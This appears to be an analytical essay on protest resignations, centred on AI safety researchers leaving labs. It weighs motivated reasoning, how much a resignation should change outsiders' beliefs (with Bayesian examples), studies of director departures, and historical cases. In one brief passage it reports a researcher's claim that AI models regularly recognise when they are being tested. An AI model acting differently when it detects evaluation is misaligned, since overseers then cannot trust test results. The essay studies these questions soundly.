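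The letters are full of moral language. Clark found that officials appealed to conscience, convictions, integrity, good faith and religion, and that several said their oath required them to resign. The diplomat in Beijing told his staff that he could not deliver the notice "as a parent, patriot and Christian". Brett McGurk, the envoy to the coalition fighting Islamic State, wrote that he could not carry out his new instructions "and maintain my integrity".

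This does not show that a wish for purity drove most of these people. Clark counted a resignation only if the official had indicated that disagreement with the administration was behind it, so her collection leaves out anyone who left without giving that reason. Those who write for a newspaper also have reason to choose words that readers will respect. Some of the resignations had other causes. Clark notes that Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, had vocally supported working with the president and left an advisory forum after 200,000 customers deleted the company's app.

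### How a moral verdict can turn into a factual claim

People who think an act is wrong often also say it wouldn't work. Williams noticed this among both utilitarians and absolutists, who hold that one must never do certain things. Some absolutists argue that giving in to hijackers is pointless because hijackers don't keep promises. Williams called this "a cop-out". It may be true of some hijackers, but nobody can know in advance that it is true of all of them. Utilitarians who are uneasy about George taking the job do something similar when they point to remote effects, such as damage to his character or the bad example he would set. Williams thought people accept some claims of this sort only because they lead to the respectable answer, such as the claim that telling one particular lie makes the whole world less inclined to tell the truth.

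In both cases, he said, people treat something merely possible as fairly likely. They already have a moral feeling and are looking for consequences that would support it.

Someone deciding whether to resign could easily do the same. Suppose an engineer thinks she has a one-in-five chance of getting a dangerous test postponed if she stays for another year. She then decides that it is wrong to take the company's money. She has learned nothing new about the test, so her estimate should still be one in five. But at those odds, resigning on principle puts other people at real risk. If she comes to think the chance was only one in fifty, her leaving seems to make them hardly any less safe, and she no longer has to choose between her conscience and their safety. If her estimate fell for this reason, that would be motivated reasoning, even if she had been right to leave.

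People can just as easily reason in the other direction. An engineer who has decided that loyalty requires her to stay will be more comfortable if she believes she has a one-in-two chance of stopping the test. Otherwise she is lending her skill to a dangerous project for very little in return. So people may expect staying to achieve more if they already believe it is right. The grading experiment by Celniker and Ditto gives some reason to expect this, though its participants risked nothing comparable to losing a job.

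A resignation letter can contain both a moral claim and a claim about whether staying works, without showing which came first. T. J. Lunardi, a State Department security agent, resigned the day before Trump's inauguration. Clark reports that he acknowledged the argument that people of conscience should stay and restrain the new president, but answered that accommodating the administration would make him complicit. He also wrote that failed democracies are full of people who had believed collaboration could moderate authoritarianism. His objection to complicity is moral and would hold even if staying worked. Checking his claim about history would require counting the officials who did moderate such governments as well as those who failed.

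Erica Newland, a junior lawyer in the Justice Department, at first accepted the argument that Lunardi rejected. Her job was to revise the president's orders to make them lawful, and she believed that narrowing them made them less destructive. She came to fear that she was doing more harm than good, because the narrower orders were easier for courts to accept. After leaving, she concluded that she and her colleagues should have withheld their work altogether. Her moral view and her view of the effects changed in the same direction, as they would if one had influenced the other. But she also gave a specific reason, which someone could test by comparing how courts treated the earlier and later versions of an order.

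Organisations that behave badly often ignore objections too. Rick Bright, who ran a federal agency that develops medical countermeasures, objected to drugs that the president was promoting against Covid-19. By his account, his superiors then pushed him aside and gave him no work. An employee whose organisation treats a warning this way has grounds to think both that it is behaving badly and that it won't listen to her. The members who resigned from the AIDS council could also point out that six months later Trump dismissed everyone who had stayed. So a leaver's belief that staying was both wrong and useless isn't suspicious in itself. It would be more suspicious if she believed this about every organisation she disapproved of, including ones where objectors had plainly got results.

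When a person who resigns admits that acting on her principles had a downside, this is some evidence against the bias, since she would have no need to admit it if she had adjusted the facts to suit her conscience. She might say that the laboratory will probably be a little less safe without her but that she still won't work there. Coxon came close to this when he said that he might have had more impact by staying.

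### Admiration and resentment

Keeping one's hands clean can also earn admiration, sometimes even from people who reject the leaver's argument. After Coxon resigned, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Huang also questioned Coxon's claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. If people can expect such praise whether or not they are right about the danger, they have a motive to resign that has nothing to do with the danger.

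The strength of that motive depends on the person's circle. A researcher whose friends all work at AI companies may expect more embarrassment than praise, and most people who resign never attract a chief executive's attention. The same newspaper reported that Coxon's friends hadn't thought him especially likely to quit for ethical reasons, which counts slightly against the idea that he was living up to a reputation.

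A refusal can also cause resentment, because it implies that those who carry on are doing something wrong. They can dismiss that criticism by deciding that the person who refused is vain. Hannah Arendt, who wrote about personal responsibility under dictatorship, observed that people who reject the "lesser evil" argument are usually accused of not wanting to dirty their hands. If the older chemist in Williams's story has come to accept his own part in weapons research, he may likewise find it easier to think of George as squeamish than as right.

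Accusing people who resign of wanting to keep their hands clean may protect the accuser. The accusation could still be true, and so could the warning of a leaver who does want clean hands. Clark quotes the lawyer Susan Hennessey, who wrote just after the 2016 election that staying home "to satisfy ideals of personal integrity" would not make the world safer. One can test that claim by asking what officials who joined the administration prevented.

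### Coxon's shares

Audiences often judge whether someone left with clean hands by what he still owns. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months, and employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said in Axios' *Scoop*. But he kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI, which he had accused of the same recklessness.

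By Williams's reasoning, Coxon's loss of his Anthropic shares counts somewhat against a charge of self-indulgence. The shares would have vested in November 2026, the month the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But the size of a sacrifice depends on what a person has left and how much he minds the loss. Coxon still had his OpenAI shares, and Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports him saying that the money barely figured in his decision. This account makes him sound more sincere, but it also makes the loss weaker evidence of how much he was willing to suffer for his beliefs.

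According to the same profile, Coxon had arranged a week before resigning to move from training models to researching how to make them safer. He could therefore have stopped doing the work he objected to without leaving the company. His leaving anyway suggests he wanted more than to avoid taking part in that work. He may have wanted, on moral grounds, to dissociate himself from Anthropic as a whole, or he may have predicted that safety research there couldn't do enough, or both.

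On 9 November, at an event at Stanford University, the political philosopher Rob Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, according to NDTV. He agreed that it was "blood money" and that he could take the moral high ground by giving it away. He said he would donate it if he thought doing so "would change anything". People on social media ridiculed him. A few days later, according to The Standard, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, which he didn't name.

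Reich had asked about moral standing, and Coxon's answer was partly about effects. It resembles the older chemist's argument, since in both, a gesture is pointless if it changes nothing. It is also convenient to believe, because it saves the believer money. But Coxon had just said he liked money, so he was hardly using the argument to hide that reason.

Whether he was right depends on how he would give up the shares. If he surrendered them, OpenAI would carry on as before and the other shareholders would each own slightly more of it. If he sold them and donated the proceeds, a safety organisation could use the money to hire people. He eventually promised to do the second, which could do some good even if embarrassment prompted the promise. But because the promise followed the ridicule, it is weaker evidence of his convictions than it would have been in September. He has also yet to carry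 it out, and the shares may be hard to sell until OpenAI goes public, which it plans to do in 2027.

It was reasonable to ask about the shares, since Coxon had offered the loss of his Anthropic equity as evidence that he had nothing to gain. But it is hard to say which way his OpenAI shares would bias him. If governments took his advice and slowed the companies down, OpenAI would probably be worth less, and his shares would lose value. On this view he was arguing against his own interest, and the shares made him more credible. Sceptics who think that talk of dangerous AI is advertising for powerful AI would draw the opposite conclusion, as would the critics described by Hindustan Times, who regard his exit as part of a plot to bring in regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon hasn't disclosed how many shares he owns, so outsiders can't tell how large the incentive is in either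 direction.

People who stay don't usually face the same test. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* treats the new wealth of Anthropic's employees, many of whom will become millionaires, mainly as an opportunity for charities, and the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares. Yet an employee who thinks the company is dangerous and stays has at least as strong a financial reason to misjudge the danger as a former employee with shares in a rival. Critics hold the leaver to a higher standard because he has made a public moral accusation, and he looks like a hypocrite if he profits from the business he condemns. That criticism is fair, but his principles may be sound even if he doesn't live by them.

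Listening only to people without shares would also exclude many of the best-informed witnesses, since someone who leaves after four months has less to give up but has also seen less. Axios points out that researchers who had resigned from other companies over safety, particularly Google, left after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested.

The shares matter most for claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as what Coxon's colleagues said in private about their fears. Researchers with access to the models can check, for instance, his remark to Axios that AI models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, so the shares matter much less there.

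## What leavers expect a resignation to say, and what outsiders can learn from it

Most people who hear that a researcher has resigned in protest can't check her evidence. They know that she left, roughly why, and perhaps what she lost by leaving. The signal value of her resignation is how far those facts should change an outsider's belief about the organisation. She has to estimate this value before she leaves, because she gives up her influence inside partly in the hope that outsiders will listen. They will listen only if they notice her resignation, understand her reasons and believe her, and even then they may do nothing. Psychologists have found that people misjudge several of these steps, although most participants were students and none of the experiments involved resigning.

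### Being noticed and being understood

People overestimate how much others notice them, an error known as the spotlight effect. Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky (2000), in *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment*, had 15 students put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which most students at their university would have found embarrassing. Each then briefly entered a room where other students were filling in questionnaires. The wearers guessed that 46 percent of the people in the room could say who was on the shirt, but only 23 percent could. In a second experiment, the wearers chose a shirt they were happy to be seen in, with a picture of Bob Marley, Jerry Seinfeld or Martin Luther King. They guessed 48 percent, but only 8 percent could name the person.

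Gilovich and colleagues also showed a video of the Manilow procedure to 30 students who hadn't worn the shirt, and these students made much lower guesses than the wearers. This suggests that the wearers expected more attention because they were the ones in the shirt, not simply because they thought people are observant. A test of leavers' forecasts would need a similar comparison.

The error isn't especially flattering, however. In a third experiment, 193 students discussed the problems of inner cities in small groups, then predicted how the other members would rank them. The students overestimated how much the others thought they had advanced the discussion, but they overestimated even more how many of their speech errors and offensive remarks the others had noticed. Someone who only wanted to think well of herself would not exaggerate her blunders. Gilovich and colleagues think people start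 from their own vivid experience and don't adjust enough for others not sharing it. A researcher who has spent six months deciding whether to resign could likewise expect too much attention without being vain.

In the Manilow experiment, the students who expected more people to notice their shirts did tend to be noticed by more people. Similarly, a well-known scientist is probably right to expect a bigger audience than a junior engineer. Some leavers may expect too small an audience. Coxon, whose post had more than 115 million views within days, says the response surprised him.

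People who notice a resignation may still misunderstand it. Psychologists use the term "illusion of transparency" for people's tendency to overestimate how easily others can read their thoughts and feelings. For example, an engineer who resigns after reading three alarming incident reports might write that she can no longer support the company's direction. To her, the sentence obviously refers to the reports, but a reader who has never heard of them might think she objects to a military contract or is tired.

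Coxon explained himself at more length than that, and readers still missed part of his argument. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he claimed that the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate to the pressure on it, but not that it was fake. He also claimed that private companies shouldn't decide alone to develop such systems. He foresaw one misreading. His posts, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes, include the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt," but some critics still suspected a plot.

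### Asking one person and addressing everyone

Other research suggests that people underestimate their influence. Flynn and Lake (2008), in *If you need help, just ask*, found that people who asked others directly for help underestimated the chance of agreement by as much as 50 percent. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, count at least 12 studies with this result, in which participants approached more than 14,000 strangers. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, point out that people make the same error with unethical requests, such as asking someone to vandalise a library book. The usual explanation is that people making a request don't appreciate how awkward it is to refuse someone face to face.

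If this applied to resignations, leavers would expect too little from them. But Roghanizad and Bohns found that people who ask in writing expect too much. They had 45 students each ask ten strangers to complete a questionnaire, either in person or by email. In a second experiment, 60 students each asked seven people who had already agreed to a small paid task to correct a document for free.

| Request | Expected to agree | Agreed |
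|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, in person (of 10) | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Questionnaire, by email (of 10) | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Unpaid editing, in person (of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Unpaid editing, by email (of 7) | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The last row probably understates the problem, because it leaves out the many people who never answered the email. In that experiment, recipients trusted the students making requests much less by email than in person, but the students expected no such difference. They knew they were honest and didn't realise how hard it was for a stranger to tell this from an email.

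A public resignation is more like the email than the conversation. Coxon urged researchers at the laboratories to "call for different conditions", but he was writing to thousands of people, any of whom could scroll past without having to refuse him. So a leaver will probably overestimate the share of her readers who will act. She may also expect too little from a conversation in which she could have asked a manager or colleague for help before she left, and both errors would make leaving look better than it is.

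There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The students asked strangers for only a few minutes of their time, while a chief executive who postpones a release gives up far more, so a researcher who expects him to refuse may well be right. A public appeal can also succeed even if very few readers respond. If two percent of a million readers wrote to their representatives, they would send 20,000 letters.

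### How much one resignation should change an outsider's mind

In an invented example, an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain laboratory is seriously unsafe. He knows of one safety researcher there. She has a 10 percent chance of resigning publicly within the year if the laboratory is unsafe, and a 4 percent chance if it isn't, because people at safe laboratories also misjudge dangers and fall out with their managers. She then resigns publicly.

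The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an event is if a claim is true than if it is false, which here is 10 / 4 = 2.5. By Bayes' theorem, the outsider should multiply his odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (0.30 / 0.70) × 2.5 ≈ 1.07

Odds of 1.07 to 1 are a probability of 52 percent, so he should now think it slightly more likely than not that the laboratory is unsafe. Someone who started at 5 percent should move only to about 12 percent.

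The researcher might expect much more. She may feel that she weighs evidence so carefully that she would have had only a 1 percent chance of resigning from a safe laboratory. She would then put the likelihood ratio at 10 and expect the outsider's belief to rise to 81 percent. She might be right about herself. But the outsider can't see how careful she was, so he has to treat her as a typical leaver, and his belief will end up 29 percentage points lower than she expected. If every leaver thinks she is more careful than the typical leaver, most of them are wrong, but no one could tell that from a single case, only from the group.

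She can narrow the gap by publishing what sets her apart, such as a record of earlier predictions or the test results that alarmed her. The outsider would then have more evidence than the fact that she left.

### Why the number of resignations matters

The outsider in the example was already watching one researcher, but newspaper readers usually hear about whichever researcher happens to resign. Suppose the laboratory employs 100 such researchers, who decide independently. The chance that at least one resigns within the year is 1 − 0.96^100, or about 98 percent, if the laboratory is safe, and above 99.99 percent if it is unsafe. The likelihood ratio is barely more than 1, so a reader who learns only that somebody has resigned should still put the chance that the laboratory is unsafe at about 30 percent.

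The number of resignations is much more informative, because we would expect about four from the safe laboratory and ten from the unsafe one. If k of the 100 resign, the likelihood ratio is 2.5^k × (0.90 / 0.96)^(100 − k).

| Resignations in the year | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's belief that the laboratory is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 3% |
| 7 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 63% |
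| 10 | 29 | 92% |

In the top row, the outsider becomes almost certain that the laboratory is safe, even though one person resigned, because the other 99 stayed. Each person who stayed is weak evidence of safety, but together they outweigh the one who left. They would provide little reassurance if people hardly ever resigned. For example, if the chances of resigning were 1 percent at an unsafe laboratory and 0.4 percent at a safe one, a single resignation would raise the outsider's belief that the laboratory is unsafe to 37 percent.

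The table also assumes that the researchers decide independently. If ten friends resign together because one of them persuaded the rest, their exits provide little more evidence than one exit would. The same is true if ten people leave because a rival offered them all better jobs.

The best-known count from a real laboratory is from OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could do most economically valuable work. By August, about 16 were left. How alarming it is to lose nearly half the group within a year depends on how many would have left anyway. If a fifth of such staff normally leave in a year, we would expect six exits, but if two-fifths do, we would expect twelve, and fourteen would be unremarkable.

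Kokotajlo said the exits weren't coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up", but they could still have had a common cause. OpenAI had dissolved its team on controlling future systems after Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May. Some of the team's members moved to other teams and continued similar work, but others may have left because their project had ended. If so, the exits would be evidence about the company's priorities, but not fourteen independent judgments of its safety. Kokotajlo suspected that many of the leavers shared his view that OpenAI was close to building the kind of systems the team had worked on controlling and wasn't ready for them, but he couldn't speak for all of them. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing safe systems.

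Counts across the whole industry are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) called Coxon's resignation at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. Five is a small number for companies that employ thousands of people, but a single mass statement can represent many objectors. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development, The National reported. Signing requires much less sacrifice than resigning, so each signature is weaker evidence of a strong objection. But the petition includes people who objected and stayed in their jobs, who are left out of a count of resignations.

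### Sincerity and accuracy

The invented laboratory also shows why a leaver's sacrifice is better evidence of her sincerity than of the danger. Suppose a researcher has a 50 percent chance of becoming convinced that her laboratory is unsafe if it is, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. One in five of those who are convinced resigns, and nobody else does. The chances of resigning are then 10 percent and 4 percent, as before, so the likelihood ratio is still 2.5 even though every leaver is sincere. It would rise only if researchers were better at telling safe laboratories from unsafe ones.

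A high cost can help with this indirectly. If people who stand to lose a fortune recheck their evidence before resigning, those with weak evidence will tend to stay, so a resignation will be a better sign that the evidence is strong. But a rich researcher may still resign on weak evidence, and a poorer one may stay despite having strong evidence.

Critics of AI companies want evidence of sincerity from the companies too. After Coxon's posts, the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk of catastrophe should appear in the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes him as calling this the best test of whether the company seriously believes in the risk. The test is weaker than he suggests. Companies list remote dangers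 in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so leaving the risk out would have revealed more than including it.

### What colleagues who stayed can confirm

Coxon wrote in his posts that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that many of them express this fear in private but phrase it more mildly for the press, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly. Three Anthropic researchers who had not resigned publicly supported some of this. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct about what people there believe. According to an earlier report in Fortune (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

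Their support is most valuable for the claim about beliefs. Coxon could have misheard his colleagues or remembered only the gloomiest of them, but Hubinger was describing his own opinion. Even so, Hubinger confirmed a slightly weaker claim than Coxon's, because his estimate covered the next ten years, while Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", which is about four years away.

Hubinger disagreed at least in part with Coxon about whether Anthropic is acting responsibly. He wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best" and that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, which might arise once AI can improve itself. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for making such systems safe and isn't clearly on track to have one. For an outsider, this may be the most useful statement in the exchange, because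 nobody can measure a 10 percent chance of extinction, but Hubinger, as head of alignment science, is in a very good position to know whether his company has a plan.

Confirmation from a stayer can be stronger evidence than a second resignation. A stayer has no departure to justify, and may annoy his employer by speaking when he could easily have kept quiet. In the invented laboratory, suppose the resignation has left the outsider 52 percent confident that the laboratory is unsafe, and he asks one of the leaver's colleagues whether she is right. The colleague would publicly agree with probability 20 percent if the laboratory is unsafe and 4 percent if it isn't. If he agrees, the likelihood ratio is 5, and the outsider's confidence should rise to 84 percent.

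The real confirmations are probably weaker evidence than that. Anthropic had already published warnings about these risks, and Hubinger pointed out that he was repeating what the company had said about self-improving AI, so he may have risked little by speaking. The three also selected themselves from a large workforce, in which somebody is almost sure to resign and somebody else is almost sure to agree with whoever does. All three work on safety at the same company and have probably read many of the same reports, so if those reports exaggerate the danger, all three could be wrong for the same reason.

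### What investors learn when directors resign

The closest thing to a measurement of how much outsiders learn from a resignation comes from company boards, because investors trade shares as soon as they hear that a director has left. In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck (2010) studied 52 resignation announcements from 1990 to 2003 by outside directors, who sit on a board without working for the firm. In half the announcements, the directors said they were busy or gave personal reasons. Dewally and Peck classed the other half as conflicts, mostly because the directors blamed uncooperative management or other trouble at the firm.

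After the conflict resignations, share prices fell by 1.2 percent in a day and 3.1 percent over three days, relative to what the wider market's movements would predict. They did not fall significantly after the other resignations. So investors treated resignations in protest, unlike ordinary departures, as bad news. But the sample is small, and the conflict group includes resignations announced without a reason.

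The critics also seem to have had grounds for complaint. The firms they left had weak boards and falling sales, and their accounts showed signs that managers had inflated earnings. Dewally and Peck think these directors resigned publicly partly to protect their own reputations. Many were finance professionals in their fifties who had sat on audit committees and would have looked bad if a scandal broke. What they told investors was still worth hearing despite this selfish motive.

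*Boardroom Brawls*, by Anup Agrawal and Chen at the University of Alabama, also found that share prices fell sharply when directors left amid a public quarrel. These companies were more likely to lose their stock exchange listing within the following year.

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied a much larger group of directors, most of whom left without protest. They used a statistical model to identify surprise departures, in which a director left despite, for example, a better than 75 percent chance of serving another year. They checked whether the firm suffered a bad event in the next twelve months, such as having to correct its accounts, facing a fraud lawsuit or making a poor acquisition. The average rate of such events was 18.8 percent. The rate was about three percentage points higher after a surprise departure,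 but no different after an expected one, such as a retirement.

In the terms of the earlier example, a surprise departure has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A director's quiet departure is therefore a weak warning, even though the director has seen the firm from inside. Only two of the surprise departure announcements that Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied cited a disagreement with management, so the figure is weak evidence about resignations in protest. Share prices fell by 0.4 to 0.7 percent around the surprise announcements, much less than after the conflict resignations that Dewally and Peck studied. Investors may learn more when a director states an objection, but the gap could also reflect the different firms and periods in the two studies.

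A bad year after a director leaves could also mean that losing the director hurt the firm. To test this, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at directors who had died, since they had not chosen to leave. Most kinds of bad event did not become more common after a death, which suggests that the directors who chose to leave did so because they saw trouble coming. The evidence is less clear for sudden collapses in the share price, which the loss of the director may have partly caused.

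Investors also reacted too little. The affected firms' shares kept doing badly for a year after the surprise departures, so the first fall in price had not reflected all the bad news. A leaver accused of overrating her signal might therefore be right about how much outsiders should learn from her exit, and overestimate only how much they will learn.

An AI researcher's resignation is harder to interpret than a director's. A board is small, so one director is a sizeable share of it, whereas a large laboratory will lose somebody in most years however it behaves. Investors also find out within a year or two whether the accounts were false, and over many cases they can learn how seriously to take a director's resignation. Outsiders have no such record for AI laboratories. If nobody has died by 2036, that won't show that Hubinger was wrong, because something with a 10 percent chance of happening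 usually doesn't happen. His statement that Anthropic has no plan is easier to test, since the company could publish one and let other researchers judge it.

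## What protest resignations have achieved

Whether leavers expect too much from resigning depends on how much resigning usually achieves. Nobody has a complete list of protest resignations and their results. Scholars and watchdogs have mostly counted who left and tracked their later careers. Resignations also tend to become famous because something happened afterwards, so the famous cases make resigning look more effective than it is. Even so, the record suggests that leavers have seldom stopped the decision they resigned over, but that a few have had much larger effects than they could reasonably have expected.

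### Resignations from government

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck made the best-known count in *Resignation in Protest* (1975), a study of officials who resigned during the twentieth century. They counted an exit as a protest if the official criticised the government clearly and under his own name, at any time from six months before leaving to two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, a critical notice of the book in a Canadian law journal, gives their main figures:

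| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resigning officials who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet leavers who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Among the Americans, 11.8 percent of the protesters eventually returned to government in some post, compared with 35.8 percent of those who left quietly. The figures for protesters would fit a group as small as 34, of whom four returned, one of them to a post as good as the old one. In a group that size, one more return to an equally good post would have doubled the share of such returns from 3 to 6 percent.

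The law professor Benjamin Davis (2017), in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, quotes Weisband and Franck's conclusion that "ostracism, rather than respectability, is the probable reward for ethical autonomy". He therefore advised American officials not to resign in protest, but to leave quietly or argue from inside until they were fired. Shapiro thought the figures were weaker evidence, since some protesters may never have returned to government because the other party held the White House or because they no longer wanted to. British ministers also sit in Parliament, so they have a platform and a way back.

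All these numbers describe what people lose by resigning, not what their resignations achieve. Weisband and Franck held that every protest resignation benefits the political system, even if the policy stays the same and even if the protester is wrong about it. Someone who resigned and accepted this could never discover that she had overestimated what her resignation achieved. Shapiro answered that one has to look at the consequences, and that people find Weisband and Franck's best example persuasive only because they like how it ended.

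In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Elliot Richardson, the attorney general, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned instead of carrying out the order. The resignations did not prevent the dismissal, because Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox that evening. But Shapiro credits them with helping to force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes and with starting the process that led to the impeachment inquiry.

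Bork had also opposed the dismissal and considered resigning. He told Congress that he stayed because more resignations would have crippled the Justice Department, and because Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both urged him to stay. People usually credit the outcome to the two men who left, but it also depended on Bork, who kept the prosecution team running and appointed Leon Jaworski to lead it.

Resigning in protest is more common in Britain, but it doesn't always work there either. Anthony Eden resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 over Neville Chamberlain's foreign policy, but Chamberlain continued it. People who leave quietly can achieve a great deal. Thomas Jefferson left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without attacking the president in public. He had already encouraged James Madison to answer the government's defenders in print, and he later led the opposition party that defeated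 the policies he disliked. Under Weisband and Franck's definition, he would count as someone who failed to protest.

An effect is harder to trace when years pass between the resignation and the change. According to The Intercept (2017), American officials had last resigned in protest on a significant scale in the early 1990s. George Kenney left the State Department in 1992 over the American response to the war in Bosnia, and several colleagues followed in 1993. The United States led a NATO bombing campaign there in 1995, which was much closer to what they had wanted. But by then the massacre at Srebrenica had given governments a more obvious reason to act.

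### A model in which quitting changes nothing

Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, modelled an official's choice mathematically. A president and an official each try to work out a usable policy, and the more effort either makes, the likelier he or she is to succeed. The president chooses the final policy. The official then either helps to carry it out or quits, and an election follows that may bring in a friendlier president. She quits if

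loss from carrying out the policy > expected value of still being there after the election.

Quitting spares her the loss because, as Cameron and de Figueiredo put it, she leaves with "clean hands".

In this model, moderates are the most likely to quit. When a hostile president imposes a policy, every official on the other side loses the same amount, whether she wanted a small or large change in the opposite direction. But an official who wants a large change has more to gain from a friendly successor. If the loss is 10, a moderate who values her chance of serving the next president at 6 will leave, while a more radical colleague who values it at 14 will wait. As the two parties alternate in power, agencies lose their committed moderates and keep the radicals and the people who only want a salary.

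Cameron and de Figueiredo conclude that these exits do the president negligible immediate harm. This follows largely from their assumptions. In their model, someone else always carries out the policy if the official quits. The model also fixes the odds of the next election in advance, so a resignation can't sway voters, and the official cannot address them, which in Hirschman's terms is exit without voice. In 1973 a replacement did carry out the order, as in the model, but the effects came from a public reaction that the model leaves out.

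The model also assumes that people who quit lose all influence over policy. A 2026 conference paper, *Quitting in Protest, but to Where*, disputes this using LinkedIn data on federal employees who left around changes of president. It finds that those who care about policy go disproportionately to non-profits and continue to influence policy from there. LinkedIn profiles can show where these people work, but are much weaker evidence of whether anyone in government listens to them.

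### Seventy-two resignations

A more recent count by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, drew on resignation letters, news reports and other public information. It found 72 officials who had resigned after being asked to do something they thought illegal or contrary to their oath, all in the first eight months of Donald Trump's second term, as Common Dreams notes. The total overstates the number of independent decisions, because 21 of the officials worked in the same technology office and signed a joint letter.

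CREW measured how much experience the government lost, but not whether the resignations changed any policy. The lost experience is a drawback of resigning, and the agencies also have fewer people willing to refuse an order.

One of CREW's cases shows how hard it would be to count successes. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors in New York to drop a corruption case against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, the interim head of their office, resigned, and at least six other prosecutors followed. One of them, Hagan Scotten, refused to file the motion to dismiss and wrote to the official behind the order that another lawyer would eventually be "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to do it. Other lawyers did file the motion, as he had predicted. People who resign in protest rarely leave a written prediction of what their exit will achieve.

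But the department had asked to keep the option of reviving the charges, which would have given it leverage over the mayor. In April the judge dismissed the case permanently, which ended the prosecution but denied the department that option. The judge said the arrangement looked like a bargain. The ruling might have been the same without the resignations, though the prosecutors' letters had made the alleged bargain public.

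### Resignations over technology

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas joined a panel advising the Pentagon on computing for President Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles. He soon resigned and published his reasons in short essays. He argued that the software would have to work the first time it was needed, in an attack that nobody could realistically rehearse, so nobody would ever have good grounds to trust it. The panel continued without him and reported that a suitable design could solve the computing problem. Congress kept funding the programme. The Pentagon reorganised it in 1993, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and physicists had raised their own doubts about the weapons.

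Parnas persuaded neither his panel nor the government. But other engineers could check his argument without seeing secret documents or trusting his character, and they kept discussing it long after the programme changed.

The best-known success was at Google. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract. Since almost all of the protesters stayed, it's hard to say what the resignations added. They may have made the letter more threatening, because managers had to guess how many signers would leave and would probably guess higher after a dozen had done so.

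The success was also limited, and the protest looks less effective now than it would have in 2019. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Google promised soon after the protest not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. The following year, Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over another Pentagon contract.

Daniel Kokotajlo achieved a smaller result that is easier to trace to him. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. In May the news site Vox reported the terms. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and within days OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back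 their shares.

Kokotajlo had objected to specific terms that the company could easily change. It also helped that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned in the same week as the Vox report, when many people were already wondering what former employees weren't allowed to say. The new terms left employees who departed later freer to speak. But Kokotajlo had resigned because he didn't trust the leadership to manage superintelligence, and OpenAI made no comparable concession about that.

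### Typical and average reach

The reach of a resignation post is easier to measure than its effect on policy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives figures for three posts by AI researchers:

| Post | Views |
|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

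The three researchers' posts had a median of 6.1 million views and a mean of about 36 million, counting Coxon's post as 100 million. A researcher who expects her own post to get 20 million views is expecting more than three times the median but only a little over half the mean. If all three had predicted 36 million, two would have been badly disappointed, but their predictions would have added up to about the right total.

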